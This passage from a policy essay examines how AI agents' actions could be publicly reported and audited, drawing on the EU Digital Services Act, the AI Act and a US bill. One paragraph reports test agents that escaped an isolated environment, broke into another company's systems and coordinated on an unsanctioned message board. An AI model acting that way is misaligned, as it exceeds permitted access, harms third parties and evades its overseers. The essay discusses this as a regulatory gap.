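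A data catalogue would be the easiest part to copy, and companies could publish one before giving anyone access to their logs. It might state whether the logs record who approved each action, which rule allowed it and whether anyone later undid it, and how long the company keeps them. Researchers would then know in advance that, for example, Claude Code's log puts standing rules and automatic approval under the same label. The platforms' catalogues are a poor model so far. Weller described them in a keynote as underdeveloped and highly superficial, and the DSA40 Collaboratory suggested in a talk that a standard format be required.

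A rule modelled on Article 40(12) would achieve less, because little of what agents do is public. Code on GitHub is an exception, and researchers have already used it to study who reviews agents' work.

The long deadlines would be a bigger problem for agents than for platforms, because a provider might replace a model and delete its logs while a researcher was still waiting for a decision. A rule could require the provider to preserve the relevant logs as soon as the coordinator receives an application. The limit of one company per application would also be awkward, because a researcher might need three approvals to study one refund if its records were split between the model's provider, an online shop and a payment company.

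### What agent logs contain

An agent's log can contain private messages, clients' files, and the passwords or access keys the agent used, whereas a platform's archive of moderated content consists largely of things people had shared with others. If a law firm's agent summarises a contract, the log may include the whole text. The firm's client and the other party to the contract may never have dealt with the company that holds the log.

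Passwords and keys are the simplest of these to handle, since hardly any research needs them. The provider could remove them automatically before sharing anything, although software might miss a password typed in the middle of an ordinary sentence. A leaked password could let an outsider take control of a firm's systems, but the firm can change it, whereas nobody can undo the leak of a confidential contract.

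Business customers have their own claims to confidentiality, but Article 40 gives them little say. The coordinator must consider the interests of a service's users when it chooses the access method, but only the platform can ask for an amendment. The delegated act lets the coordinator invite the researcher and another country's coordinator to the mediation, but does not provide for inviting the platform's customers. Under the same procedure, the law firm would have to rely on the AI company to defend the secrets of the firm's clients. The company might make little effort, or it might use those secrets as an excuse to withhold data that would embarrass it.

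A rule for agents could give business customers their own right to object, but this would be slow if a request covered thousands of them. The rule could instead give researchers only the logs of customers who had agreed in advance. Those customers might supervise their agents more carefully than others do, in which case the results would overstate how common human review is.

Some providers promise not to keep logs. Under the delegated act, a platform can justify an amendment to a data request by showing that the data do not exist. A provider could therefore reduce what it has to share by recording less. A rule could prevent this by requiring a minimum record of each action, such as its type, its time and who or what allowed it. These records would contain none of the customer's files or messages, though even timing can reveal something about a business.

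### Research purposes beyond "systemic risk"

The EU designed the DSA's list of systemic risks for platforms, and the list covers some harms from agents better than others. It includes threats to the right to non-discrimination, such as an agent rejecting job applicants because of their sex, and threats to consumer protection, such as an agent misleading shoppers. But an agent that deletes a company's records may harm only that company, and this harm does not clearly fit any category on the list. A lack of human review is not a listed risk, although researchers could study it as a cause of one.

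A broad reading of "systemic risk" might cover more of what agents do. Such risks can come from how people use a service as well as from its design, and Digital Watch reports that the European Commission rejected X's narrow reading of the term. But a researcher who relied on a broad reading might wait months and then learn that the coordinator disagreed. A rule for agents could avoid this by listing the research purposes it permits, such as studying financial losses, unauthorised access, destroyed data and whether human review works. Including human review would let researchers examine careless approvals before they cause harm.

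Researchers may soon be able to test how far the current wording extends. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* argues that ChatGPT and similar services already pose systemic risks in the DSA's sense. The European Commission has since brought ChatGPT, which it called a "hybrid service", under the heavier duties (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Researchers could therefore request internal data about ChatGPT from January 2027, but perhaps not about its use as an agent.

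### Queries that return only totals

A company could also keep its logs in-house and run the researchers' analysis for them. It would first give them a description of the fields and some invented records in the same format. The researchers would write a program, test it on the invented records and send it to the company. The company would run it on the real logs and return only totals. The delegated act allows methods other than file transfers and secure environments, so a coordinator could probably already choose this method for a platform.

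One such query could count how many of the roughly 8,000 apparently irreversible tool calls in Anthropic's sample involved a person, without requiring outsiders to read customers' messages.

| Access method | What researchers see | Best suited to | Main weakness for agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | Copies of the records | Records without names or content | Copies may leak |
| Secure environment | Records inside a closed system | Judging individual actions | Researchers still see clients' files |
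| Query run by the company | Totals only | Counts and comparisons | Researchers cannot inspect the records behind a total |

Totals can still reveal confidential information about a single organization. Suppose a researcher learns that agents made 1,204 payments for all the hospitals in a region, and 1,150 for all but one of them. Subtraction shows that agents made 54 payments for the remaining hospital. Refusing queries about small groups would not prevent this, because both groups are large.

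Differential privacy offers better protection. In one common version, the typical size of the added noise (its standard deviation) is:

noise = √2 × k / ε

Here k is the most that one customer can change the total, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1 and each customer can change the total by only 1, the noise is about 14, which hardly matters in a total of 8,000. But one customer's agents may take thousands of actions. If a customer can change the total by 1,000, the noise rises to about 14,000 and makes the answer useless.

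The query could instead count at most ten actions per customer. This would reduce the noise to about 140, but it would underrepresent the customers who use agents most. The company would also have to limit the number of queries, because a researcher could average the noise away by repeating the same query many times.

Another weakness is that totals depend on how the company labelled its records. A query on Anthropic's sample would repeat Claude's mistakes in labelling human involvement. Combining two access methods could help correct them. Vetted researchers might read 500 calls labelled as involving a person, in a secure environment and only from customers who had agreed. If 50 of the labels were wrong, Anthropic's estimate of the share of calls with human involvement would fall from 73% to about 66%. The researchers could apply the same correction to later queries without reading more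 logs, as long as the sample was representative and the labelling method stayed the same.

Queries also find only what researchers think to ask about. Someone reading a sample of sessions might notice that users approve actions they have just tried to stop, but nobody would write a query for this without already suspecting it.

Researchers would also need some assurance that the company had run their program on complete logs. A third party could run it instead, an arrangement the delegated act allows for secure environments. The researchers could also use the agent through ordinary accounts, record, for example, 200 actions, and ask the company for the exact total from those accounts. If the company returned 140, its logs or its query would be missing 60 of the actions.

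## Audits, corrections and penalties

Auditors have worked with platforms' internal data since 2024, though no vetted researcher appears to have received any by early December 2026. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their main duties under the DSA, including transparency reports, and any voluntary codes they have signed. Smaller platforms must also publish transparency reports, but the DSA does not require an audit.

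### How the yearly audit works

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a legal study of the first audits, describes the limits on this choice. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot charge a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, systems, staff and premises, and must not interfere with the choice of samples.

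The auditor has to decide whether a transparency report contains a material error or omission that could mislead readers. It can test results, for example by recalculating a published total from the platform's raw data. It can also test controls, such as the program that counts removals and the procedure for checking that program. Either way, it needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty.

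The auditor then reaches a conclusion on each duty:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or comments on the platform's benchmarks |
| Negative | It did not comply |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 80 therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 17. If the auditor lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion, it must explain why.

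If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable, and the platform has one month to respond formally. The platform may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and explains how else it will comply.

Corrections can come late under this system. Meta told its auditor that it had miscalculated figures on moderators in its October 2023 and April 2024 reports, but the audit reports did not come out until the end of 2024.

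### What the first audits found

Zornetta analysed the first 19 audit reports. The table counts the results on the four duties most relevant to published figures. Two of the services are search engines, and only the first duty applies to them.

| Duty | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (Article 15(1)) | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Disputes and suspensions (Article 24(1)) | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
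| Records sent to the database (Article 24(5)) | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff and accuracy by language (Article 42(2)) | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Several platforms failed because they left information out. X's report gave no error rates for its automated systems and did not describe the safeguards on them. Booking.com omitted accuracy rates for five official EU languages, and its auditor considered the omission serious enough to stop further testing of that duty. Snapchat, YouTube and Meta's platforms also did not give accuracy figures by language.

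The auditor of Zalando, an online fashion shop, applied the company's own counting methods to its data and got different numbers from those in the published report. Readers could not have discovered this from the report alone. Zornetta lists Zalando as non-compliant with Article 15(1), but a separate table of overall results shows no non-compliant findings for the company, so one of the two entries must be wrong. In either case, the auditor clearly found that the report contained incorrect figures.

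LinkedIn's auditor could not tell whether the figures in the company's report were right. LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced the report, and these were too complex for the auditor to design another test.

These audits took place before the standard template applied. The template has fields for much of what platforms left out, but it can't prevent problems like Zalando's miscalculation or LinkedIn's missing documentation.

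In the second round of audits, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6% (Compact, 2026). These shares cover all the audited duties. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, still listed transparency reporting as a recurring difficulty.

### Who decides what counts as good enough

The improvement is hard to interpret because the audits have no common benchmarks. The EU's regulation on DSA audits defines audit criteria only as "the criteria against which the auditing organisation assesses compliance". In practice, platforms often propose their own criteria, and auditors test the platforms against those.

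Audits can penalise a company for setting itself a strict standard. The DSA requires platforms to submit records "without undue delay", which YouTube interpreted as within four days. It missed that target for 14% of its records and received a "partly compliant" result. If it had allowed itself a month, it might have passed with the same performance.

The regulation does not define a "material" error either. Facebook's report for late 2025 contained 7% fewer own-initiative decisions than the database. An auditor who tolerated differences of up to 5% would object, while one who tolerated 10% would not.

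In the first round of audits, Wikipedia's auditor found it compliant with the duty to use the Commission's reporting template, even though the template did not yet apply.

The European Commission has responded to such criticism by saying that auditors need flexibility to develop good practices. This was reasonable in 2023, when nobody had audited an encyclopedia, a fashion shop and a social network under the same law. But the large audit firms warned during the consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make results harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. The case for flexibility is also weaker for transparency reports now that every platform must fill in the same tables. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) does count the platforms' published benchmarks among the useful disclosures, and readers can at least see which standard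 a company chose.

### Can a paid auditor be independent?

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out nearly all of the first audits. Zornetta notes that many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms and relied heavily on the platforms' own documents. The DSA requires auditors to have expertise in both risk management and online platforms, which leaves few other candidates.

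X hired a different firm, FTI Consulting, whose report was relatively critical. It even gave negative opinions on matters the Commission was investigating, while the big three audit firms were trying to establish a norm against doing so, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Under that norm, an audit reaches no conclusion on the issues where the Commission already suspects a breach. For example, the auditor for Facebook and Instagram reached no conclusion on their database records.

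X then replaced FTI for the second round, while most platforms kept their auditors. The change may make auditors who hope to keep a client more reluctant to criticise that client, though it does not prove that X wanted a gentler auditor. FTI's report also shows that an auditor can criticise the platform that pays it.

FTI's report was lenient in places. FTI found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, but the Commission later fined X for failing to do so. FTI also passed X's database submissions, although X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions under its terms and the database contained no X records marked as automated. Few auditors in the first round systematically compared reports with the database. Some of the audits' weaknesses therefore came from the choice of tests and would remain even if someone other than the platforms paid the auditors.

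### The Commission's powers

The Commission can request information from a very large platform, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and then decide that the platform has breached the DSA. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) adds that a platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, in effect a settlement. National authorities enforce the DSA against smaller platforms.

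A fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can also impose penalties for each day a company fails to comply with a decision.

The DSA imposes many transparency duties, so a fine for a lack of transparency may not concern transparency reports. The table lists the subject of each main case.

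| Case | Duties concerned |
|---|---|
| AliExpress, commitments, June 2025 | Transparency of advertising and recommendations, including a public archive of advertisements; tracing traders; researchers' access to public data; handling of complaints |
| X, €120 million, December 2025 | Deceptive design of the blue checkmark (Article 25(1)); archive of advertisements (Article 39); researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) |
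| Temu, €200 million, May 2026 | Risks from illegal products |
| AliExpress, €550 million, July 2026 | Risks from illegal products |

The Commission's decision against X was its first for non-compliance with the DSA. According to Pingen's (2026) *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X sold its blue checkmark in a way that deceived users and exposed them to scams. The Commission also found X's archive of advertisements unreliable and too limited for researchers to study potential threats. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* reports that X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan on the other two breaches. The Commission accepted an action plan from X in July 2026.

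AliExpress, an online marketplace, agreed to have an independent trustee monitor its commitments and report to the Commission every year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The trustee is a stronger check than the yearly audit in one respect, because it follows specific promises over time. The EU still fined AliExpress over unsafe and counterfeit goods a year later. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate, according to Corder (2026) in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*.

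### No fine yet for wrong figures

None of the European Commission's fines up to early December 2026 concerned inaccurate figures in a transparency report. As of 6 November, the only fines on the Commission's list of enforcement actions, which does not cover fines by national authorities, were the three in the table. Meta's binding commitments of 30 November concerned how users report illegal content and contest decisions, and the preliminary findings against Meta three days later concerned scam advertisements.

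Booking.com did poorly on reporting in its first audit. The auditor found inaccurate figures for government orders and could not verify the records of suspended users. But when the Commission opened proceedings in October 2026, it focused on fake listings, phishing and the labelling of paid placements, according to Xinhua's *EU opens probe into Booking.com over scams, advertising transparency* (2026). The Commission's list gives Booking.com's user numbers only as "above 45" million, with a note reserving the right to act under Article 24(2), which requires platforms to publish their user numbers, but this is far short of a penalty.

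The Commission may reasonably consider scams more urgent than faulty tables in transparency reports. It may also struggle to prove a breach while key terms such as "solely automated" have no agreed meaning, because a platform can defend its number by citing its own interpretation of the term.

In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over complaint figures it considered incomplete. Facebook had published them under the Network Enforcement Act, a German law predating the Digital Services Act that made large social networks report on complaints about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about only 1,704 items, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had counted complaints made through a hard-to-find form for the German law but left out those made through its ordinary reporting button. The office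 said the report gave the public a distorted picture. Facebook replied that the law was unclear.

The DSA allows far larger fines, but the German authority had an easier case to make. Facebook's two ways to complain were publicly visible, so the authority could identify the missing group of complaints without examining Facebook's internal systems. A miscalculation like Zalando's has no such visible sign. Snapchat's two counts of notices for late 2025 differ by a factor of almost 600. They look more like the German case and may have a similar cause.

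### Checking three sets of records

In addition to comparing reports with the database, Tessa and colleagues propose checking the database against a platform's internal data.

For the internal check, a regulator or vetted researcher would obtain all the content a platform moderated in a given period, along with details such as dates and the platform's own labels. AI software would sort the content by type of violation. The regulator or researcher would then reconstruct the statement of reasons each item should have had and compare it with what the platform submitted.

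Suppose a platform removed 1,000 posts but recorded and reported only 940. The report and the database would match, so comparing them would not reveal the 60 missing removals. The internal check would reveal them if the platform had handed over complete data.

Tessa and colleagues describe the process but do not test it on a platform's internal data. The AI software would make mistakes. If it mislabelled 5% of a million posts, it would flag 50,000 records that might be correct, and people would have to examine at least a sample of them. Reconstruction would also work better for some fields than for others. A removed post contains evidence of why the platform removed it, but not of whether a moderator looked at it first. The checker would still need the platform's logs to establish that.

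Zornetta also suggests simpler steps. Platforms would have to explain how each total in a report corresponds to their database records, and auditors would have to compare the two. Smaller platforms could generate their reports directly from these records. This would save work and guarantee that the figures match, but any error in the records would also appear in the report, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

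### What an audit of agent figures would need

If a law required AI companies to report on agents but nobody tested the numbers, the reports might be properly formatted but contain errors. Experience with the DSA suggests that these errors could remain even after a yearly audit unless the law also specified what the auditor had to test.

Auditors would first need a definition of human review. In the earlier online shop example, an auditor could confirm that a person had reviewed 10%, 25% or 100% of the agent's work, depending on the unit counted. If each company could set its own benchmark, as platforms do, the auditor might certify that a company had correctly counted clicks on "approve" without checking whether those clicks involved any review of the work.

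The auditor would also need the logs. It could recalculate the published totals from them, as Zalando's auditor did, and check a random sample of the actions that the company had recorded as reviewed. If it found no false records in a sample of 300, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such records were false. An AI agent may have submitted an approval through a person's account, so the auditor would have to check more than the approval field. For example, it could check which program sent the approval and how long the action had been on screen.

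An audit can take place a year after the events, when the company may already have deleted its logs. A rule could require the company to save a random sample of them each month for the auditor. This would expose fewer customers' files than keeping every log, but the company would have to draw the sample before it knew which actions had gone wrong. The company would also need to document each step from the log to the published figure, which LinkedIn had not done.

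A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company for the work. Very large platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervision, and a similar fee could cover audits. The company then couldn't replace an auditor after a critical report. However, the regulator would have to find enough firms that understand agents and don't already work for the companies that make them.

If a company faced the same fine for an error it corrected itself as for one an auditor found, it would have little reason to look for mistakes. A rule could reduce the fine for prompt corrections and reserve the highest penalties for companies that withheld logs or repeated an error after an audit had identified it.

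## Who would have to report on AI agents

Under the DSA, it is fairly clear who has to report, because the same platform decides to remove a post, removes it and publishes the total number of removals. With an AI agent, one company may supply the model, a second may build the product and a third may use it to serve customers who see only the result. If a law required "the company" to report what its agents do, each of the three could assume another was responsible, or all three could report the same actions.

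### One refund and several sets of records

Suppose an online furniture shop uses a customer-service agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this type of agent as one that looks up a customer's orders, writes replies, issues refunds and passes some cases to staff. A software developer built the agent on another company's model and sells it to many shops.

The furniture shop's agent issues 6,000 refunds in six months, using five tool calls for each. The shop's accounting software holds the 600 largest until an employee checks them.

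| Party | What it can see | What it could report | Refunds it knows a person checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text and tool calls that pass through its model | 30,000 tool calls, including 6,000 refund requests | None |
| Product developer | Each case inside its product, and any approvals given there | 6,000 refunds | None |
| Shop | Payments, its employees' checks and later complaints | 6,000 refunds | 600 |
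| Customer | The agent's messages and the money | – | – |

If all three companies reported the refunds and a regulator added up the figures, the total would be 18,000. People would appear to have checked 3.3% of them, when the true share is 10%. The payment company that moved the money could add another 6,000 to the total.

The number of reports could grow further. The developer might use one company's model to write replies and another's to check them, so two model providers would count the same refund. The customer might also have used an AI agent to request the refund, and that agent would have its own developer and model provider.

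Only the shop knows about the 600 checks, because they happened in its accounting software. But the shop may know very little about the steps the agent took before each refund, and it knows nothing about the developer's other customers.

### How to divide the duty

The EU's AI Act already names most of these roles. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, meaning it decides what to use the system for and how, even if it has no technical control over it. The software developer is therefore the provider of the refund agent, and the shop is the deployer. A shop that built its own agent would be both.

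Outsourcing can make another company the deployer. Under the guidelines, for example, a company that orders an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer. By the same logic, if the shop hired a call centre that chose and ran the agent, the call centre would probably be the deployer.

The deployer is the closest equivalent to a platform under the DSA. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds, for example, sets the refund policy, pays the refunds and knows which ones its staff checked. But if every deployer had to report, the public would get thousands of small reports, many from businesses that have never had to keep such counts. Model providers are few, but they know the least about what happened after a tool call. Developers are between the two, since one developer could report for 2,000 shops at once.

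The duty to report could be divided according to who holds the information. The developer would publish the number of actions across all its customers, and each shop's software would send it a record of whether a person had checked each action. A model provider would report only on agents it sells under its own name, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so each refund would appear in only one report.

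This would depend on shops sending the records back, and some would not. The developer would need a separate category for actions whose review status it does not know, because counting them all as unreviewed would make its customers look careless, and counting them as reviewed would leave it no reason to ask for the records.

### Users, actions, revenue or sector

The DSA's heaviest duties begin at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A threshold based on user numbers suits content, because a harmful post does more damage the more people see it, but it suits agents much less well. Suppose a consumer app has 50 million EU users and its agent takes two actions a month for each of them, or 100 million in total. Suppose also that a developer selling to businesses has 300 customers and its agents take a million actions a month for each of them, or 300 million. The threshold would cover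 the app but not the developer, even though the developer's agents take three times as many actions.

If everyone who deals with an agent counted as a user, including the shops' customers, the developer might not know how many users it had. It would also count someone who bought from three shops as three users unless the shops shared their customer lists.

Some agents have no users. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, the agents had escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated. The evaluator METR later reported that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board where agents coordinated it. A threshold based on customers would not cover these agents, even if OpenAI had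 to report on its other products.

| Threshold | Agents it would cover | Agents it would miss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | Popular consumer agents | Business agents with few customers; internal agents | Defining a user |
| Number of actions | Heavily used agents of any kind | Those that rarely act but can do great damage | Companies can bundle several steps into one action |
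| Revenue | Those of large companies | Free or cheap agents in heavy use | Separating income from agents from other income |
| Sector | Agents in listed fields, at firms of any size | Harmful ones in other fields | Many agents work across several fields |

The number of actions is the measure closest to what a report would cover. Counting only consequential actions would work better, since a million weather lookups matter less than a thousand payments. A company would have to start counting before it knew whether it had to report. The DSA has the same problem with user counts, so it requires online platforms to publish theirs every six months.

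Revenue is easier to check because companies already have audited accounts. A list of sectors, such as the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, would cover a small recruitment firm whose agent rejects job applicants. But that list omits software engineering, which accounted for nearly half the agent actions in Anthropic's February study.

The DSA's exemption for small firms would also need rethinking. EU law generally treats a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and either its yearly turnover or its balance sheet is no more than €10 million. A company with 12 employees and a turnover of €40 million could therefore still qualify if its balance sheet was within that limit. The number of employees is a poor guide to how much a firm can do when agents, rather than people, do most of its work.

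The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, extends several concessions for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A law on AI agents that used these categories for its exemptions could leave a good deal of agent activity unreported.

How much an exemption leaves out depends on who reports. If small shops issued 60% of all refunds made with a developer's product and every shop had to report for itself, exempting the small ones would leave those refunds unreported. If the developer reported for all the shops, exempting the small ones would leave out nothing. It therefore makes sense to exempt small deployers but to decide whether a developer must report based on how much its agents do.

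### Whether the DSA already covers agents

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information that their users provide. A chatbot writes its own answers and a refund agent acts for a shop, so neither fits this description well.

OpenAI must meet the DSA's heavier duties by January 2027 because ChatGPT can search the web. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million a month, three and a half times the threshold for the heavier duties.

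The status of the rest of ChatGPT is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation does not seem to separate its functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function. The same argument could apply to an agent that uses search results to book a hotel.

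Even if that argument succeeded, the DSA's transparency reports would not include a count of what agents do, because they cover content moderation. When ChatGPT books a hotel for someone, it does not restrict a user's content or account, so no table in the standard template would include the booking.

Agents can also be users whose content is moderated. If an agent posts an advertisement and a platform removes it, the platform must report the removal as usual. But the Transparency Database has no separate field for whether an agent posted it.

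### Logs, oversight and labels under the AI Act

The AI Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. The Act's requirements then depend on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk. The furniture shop's agent is not, though a similar one could be if a lender used it in credit decisions.

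A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12), and its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The logs will be useful to companies and authorities, but the AI Act does not require anyone to publish totals from them. The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, but the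 database does not record what those systems do.

The labelling duties in Article 50 cover many more agents and have mostly applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, interpret them in three ways that matter here:

- An agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance when this will happen, the agent must disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.
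- Text, images, audio and video that an agent generates for people generally need a machine-readable mark. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission (2026).
- Web requests and browser actions that people are not meant to see need no mark.

The furniture shop's agent therefore has to mark its email about a refund, but not the instruction that moves the money. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, which the research organisation GovAI wrote before the guidelines, argued that the law probably did require labels on actions such as online payments. GovAI was concerned that people might mistake agents' likes and shares for human opinion, and thought that metadata labels were feasible. The Court of Justice could still adopt GovAI's reading. That would also help with reporting, because a payment company would not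 have to rely on the agents' developers to count the refunds that agents made.

Labels don't give the same information as a published total, and nobody has to add them up. Each of the shop's 6,000 customers may learn from a label that an AI wrote to them, but not that it issued 6,000 refunds or that employees checked 600.

The labelling rules do require companies to consider human review. Under the guidelines, the shop need not disclose that an AI drafted a message if an employee properly reviewed and sent it. It is not enough that someone could have stepped in. The guidelines do not define a proper review, but this standard is already stricter than anything in the DSA's automation fields. A company that applies it to each message could, with little extra work, count how many were properly reviewed.

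The amendments also make the Commission responsible for supervising AI systems under the AI Act if they are very large platforms or search engines or are built into one. The Commission is to start from the risk assessments and audits that these services already owe under the DSA. It could therefore examine ChatGPT under both laws. But it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so it could not count on using figures on agents obtained through the DSA to enforce the AI Act.

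### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The closest US proposal is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a June discussion draft by the Democratic senator Mark Warner. It would let people choose an agent to act for them on large online platforms. The agent would have to keep real-time records of what it did and show them to the user on request, except for any records the user had told it to delete. It would not have to publish totals.

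Warner introduced the proposal in the Senate on 21 July as S. 5051. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis lists real-time, auditable records among the bill's duties and describes the bill as pending before the Senate's commerce committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

The draft's size threshold applies to the platforms that agents visit, not to the providers of agents. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Every provider, including a person who runs an agent only for themselves, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents used the platforms' interfaces.

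The draft would not cover the furniture shop's agent, because it works for the shop, but it would cover a customer's own agent if that agent asked for a refund on a large platform. The customer could then find out exactly what their agent had done, but not whether a person had reviewed the refund decision.

Records for users could still make public totals easier to produce. The draft asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for auditable records of agents' actions. If every provider used the same format, adding up the records would be fairly simple. Users would have the right to delete their records, which would leave gaps, although a provider could keep a count after deleting the details.

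One part of the draft does require public reports. A platform that refuses an agent access on security or privacy grounds would have to give the FTC its reasons, and the FTC would publish them without personal or commercially sensitive information. This resembles the DSA's statements of reasons, since in both cases a company must explain why it refused or restricted something.

### The First Amendment and compelled reports

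A US law that required companies to publish figures on their agents would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. The most relevant case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in September 2024.

California had required large social media companies to report to its attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and on how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. X argued that this forced it to take a position on contested political questions. The court agreed that these requirements were probably unconstitutional. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, and found that California could have informed consumers in ways that interfered less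 with speech. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the requirements.

The ruling covered the numbers as well as the definitions, so a state cannot defend a reporting duty merely by saying it requires statistics. A count of posts removed as hate speech depends on what the company considers hate speech.

Courts are more lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unjustified or too burdensome. The number of refunds an agent issued seems much closer to "purely factual and uncontroversial" than the number of posts a platform considered hateful. Few people would dispute on political grounds whether a refund was issued, even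 if they disagreed about whether it was wise.

Figures on human review are a harder case. In 2015 another federal appeals court struck down a rule that made companies state that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance armed conflict in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court thought this made companies condemn themselves. An AI company might similarly object to reporting actions taken "without meaningful human review", because the phrase implies that it should have reviewed them. It would have less to object to if it had to report how many actions a person had approved beforehand and could explain how it supervises the rest.

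A dispute over California's climate laws suggests that requirements to report plain counts may hold up better in court. One law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. Business groups challenged both on First Amendment grounds. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk law, but not the emissions law, while it considered the appeal. This is limited evidence, since the order was temporary and did not decide whether either law was constitutional.

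The burden of reporting would also affect the choice of who reports. A developer that already logs every refund would struggle to argue that adding them up is too much work. A small shop that had to install new software to count its employees' checks would have a stronger case.
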